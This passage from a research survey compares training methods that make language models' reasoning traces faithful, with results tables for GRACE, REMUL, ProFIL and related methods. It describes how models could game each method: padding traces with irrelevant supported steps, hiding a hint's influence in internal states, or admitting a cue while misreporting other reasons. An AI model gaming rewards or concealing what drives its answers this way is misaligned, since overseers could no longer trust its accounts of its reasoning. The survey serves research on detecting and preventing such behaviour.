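|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| | Task reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| | Task and step rewards | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| | Task reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| | Task and step rewards | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
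| | Task reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| | Task and step rewards | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 |

The task reward alone lowered faithfulness in the smallest model from 67.7 to 63.6. The step reward more than reversed this drop and also raised accuracy. The pattern was the same in the 8B model, but the changes were smaller. In the 4B model, the task reward didn't lower faithfulness.

Accuracy and context faithfulness probably rise together here because the questions can be answered from the text, and misreading it often leads to a wrong answer. Disclosing a hint has no such connection to accuracy. Even for context faithfulness the connection is loose, since about half of the benchmark's test traces with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

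The faithfulness scores are also not fully independent of the training signal, because Qwen3.5-27B helped to label the scorer's training data and then judged the results. A Gemma model gave similar scores, but another Gemma model had helped with the labels. A better check would be to have the human annotators who labelled the benchmark's test traces rate some of the trained models' outputs.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, also reward agreement with a text, using a small classifier to check each sentence. When the final answer is right, each supported sentence gets a reward of $+1$ and each unsupported one $-1$. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the program also cuts the trace there and has the model generate the rest again. If the original output gets 0.2 and the new one 1.0, the shared beginning in effect gets their average, 0.6.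 Relative to that average, the old ending gets $-0.4$ and the new one $+0.4$, so the update acts most on the part that went wrong.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised average F1 on five question-answering datasets from 44.9% to 62.3%, and the share of answers that the text supports from 66.2% to 79.8%. The GRPO baseline raised support to 77.3% but lowered F1 to 38.7%. The support figures cover only the final answers, not the reasoning traces, which were far less well supported before training. On news questions, the text supported 67.4% of the untrained model's answers, but it supported every sentence in only 6% of the model's traces.

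A model rewarded for single steps can earn reward by adding sentences that the text supports but that play no part in reaching the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such "convincing but disconnected" steps in models trained with step-level supervision. Nie and colleagues add a penalty to limit reward hacking.

### How they compare with listener training

| Method | Training signal | Extra models in training | How a model could game it | Reported accuracy |
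|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMUL | Listeners reach the speaker's answer from part of its trace, followed by fine-tuning on correct answers | Three listeners | Stating the answer early, or giving the answer that listeners favour | 1.5 to 1.8 points above the untrained model |
| Trace-only gradients | Correct answer | None | Carrying a hint in the trace's internal states | Equal to plain GRPO on maths |
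| ProFIL | Correct answer, unless the trace is padded | A frozen copy of the model and a probe | Copying an answer and stopping at once | From 3.1 points below plain GRPO to 5.2 above |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Simulator predicts the answer to a changed prompt | A simulator | Admitting the cue and misreporting other reasons | Usually 1 to 2 points below the untrained model |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Examples of traces that admit a cue | A rewriter and a monitor | Claiming influence from every cue | Main test rewards wrong answers |
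| GRACE's step reward | Correct answer, and support for each step in a text | A step scorer | Adding supported steps that don't matter | 0.4 to 3.3 F1 points above task reward alone |

The accuracy column can't be used to rank the methods, because they are compared with different baselines. ProFIL and trace-only gradients are compared with plain GRPO, which already trains the model to answer correctly. REMUL's gain is over a model without that training. Compared with its own correctness-only run, REMUL was about 1 point less accurate for Qwen and 1.5 points less accurate for Phi-4. By that standard, trace-only gradients seem to lose less accuracy than REMUL, but they were tested on a different model and different questions.

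Differences in model size also make the methods hard to compare. The models range from 1 billion parameters in Jia and colleagues' arithmetic task to 235 billion in Hase and Potts's experiments. Hase and Potts's smallest and largest Qwen models, with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, both had a G-mean of 35% on new cues before training. After training, the smaller model reached 61% and the larger 70%. A comparison at one size could therefore mislead a developer who works at another.

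The faithfulness scores differ even more. Hint attribution covers only answers that changed, so it doesn't penalize a model for claiming that a hint influenced its answer when the hint made no difference, whereas the G-mean counts such claims as errors. REMUL's 2.5-point gain and Hase and Potts's 35-point gain are therefore on different scales.

Applying one of REMUL's tests to every method wouldn't fully solve this. If a ten-step trace's forced answer is wrong until step 4 and right from then on, its early-answering AOC is about 0.4. If ProFIL trims the trace to five steps and keeps the first four, the AOC doubles to about 0.8, even though the model relies on those four steps exactly as much as before. A fair comparison would have to count the steps or tokens before the answer settles instead of measuring their share of the trace.

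Of the methods in the REMUL experiments, direct hint training is the most similar to Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training. Direct hint training increased disclosure but reduced accuracy and early-answering AOC. Counterfactual simulation training penalises false admissions and reduced accuracy much less, so it may also avoid the loss of AOC. Running the AOC tests on Hase and Potts's models would show whether it does.

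The methods are easier to rank by how much computation they add to training, at least roughly. Trace-only gradients need no second model. In ProFIL, the frozen copy reads each finished output once, which took about 319 milliseconds on LiveCodeBench, compared with 533 for an ordinary update on a similar output. REMUL's listeners must write text, which is much slower than reading it. Hase and Potts's simulator by default predicts without reasoning first. They estimate that a small version of their experiment, with a 20-billion-parameter model, costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. In a single run, this version raised the G-mean from 0.47 to 0.82.

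Some of these methods could work together. Padding at the end of a trace can push REMUL's last cut past the answer, and ProFIL's filter would remove that padding. Jia and colleagues' changes to the update don't depend on the reward, so a developer could combine them with listener training. The update mask might be most useful in REMUL's answer-only stage, where masking would make it harder for the model to learn to override its own reasoning. The mask might also remove much of the accuracy gain, which would suggest that the gain had come from bypassing the trace.
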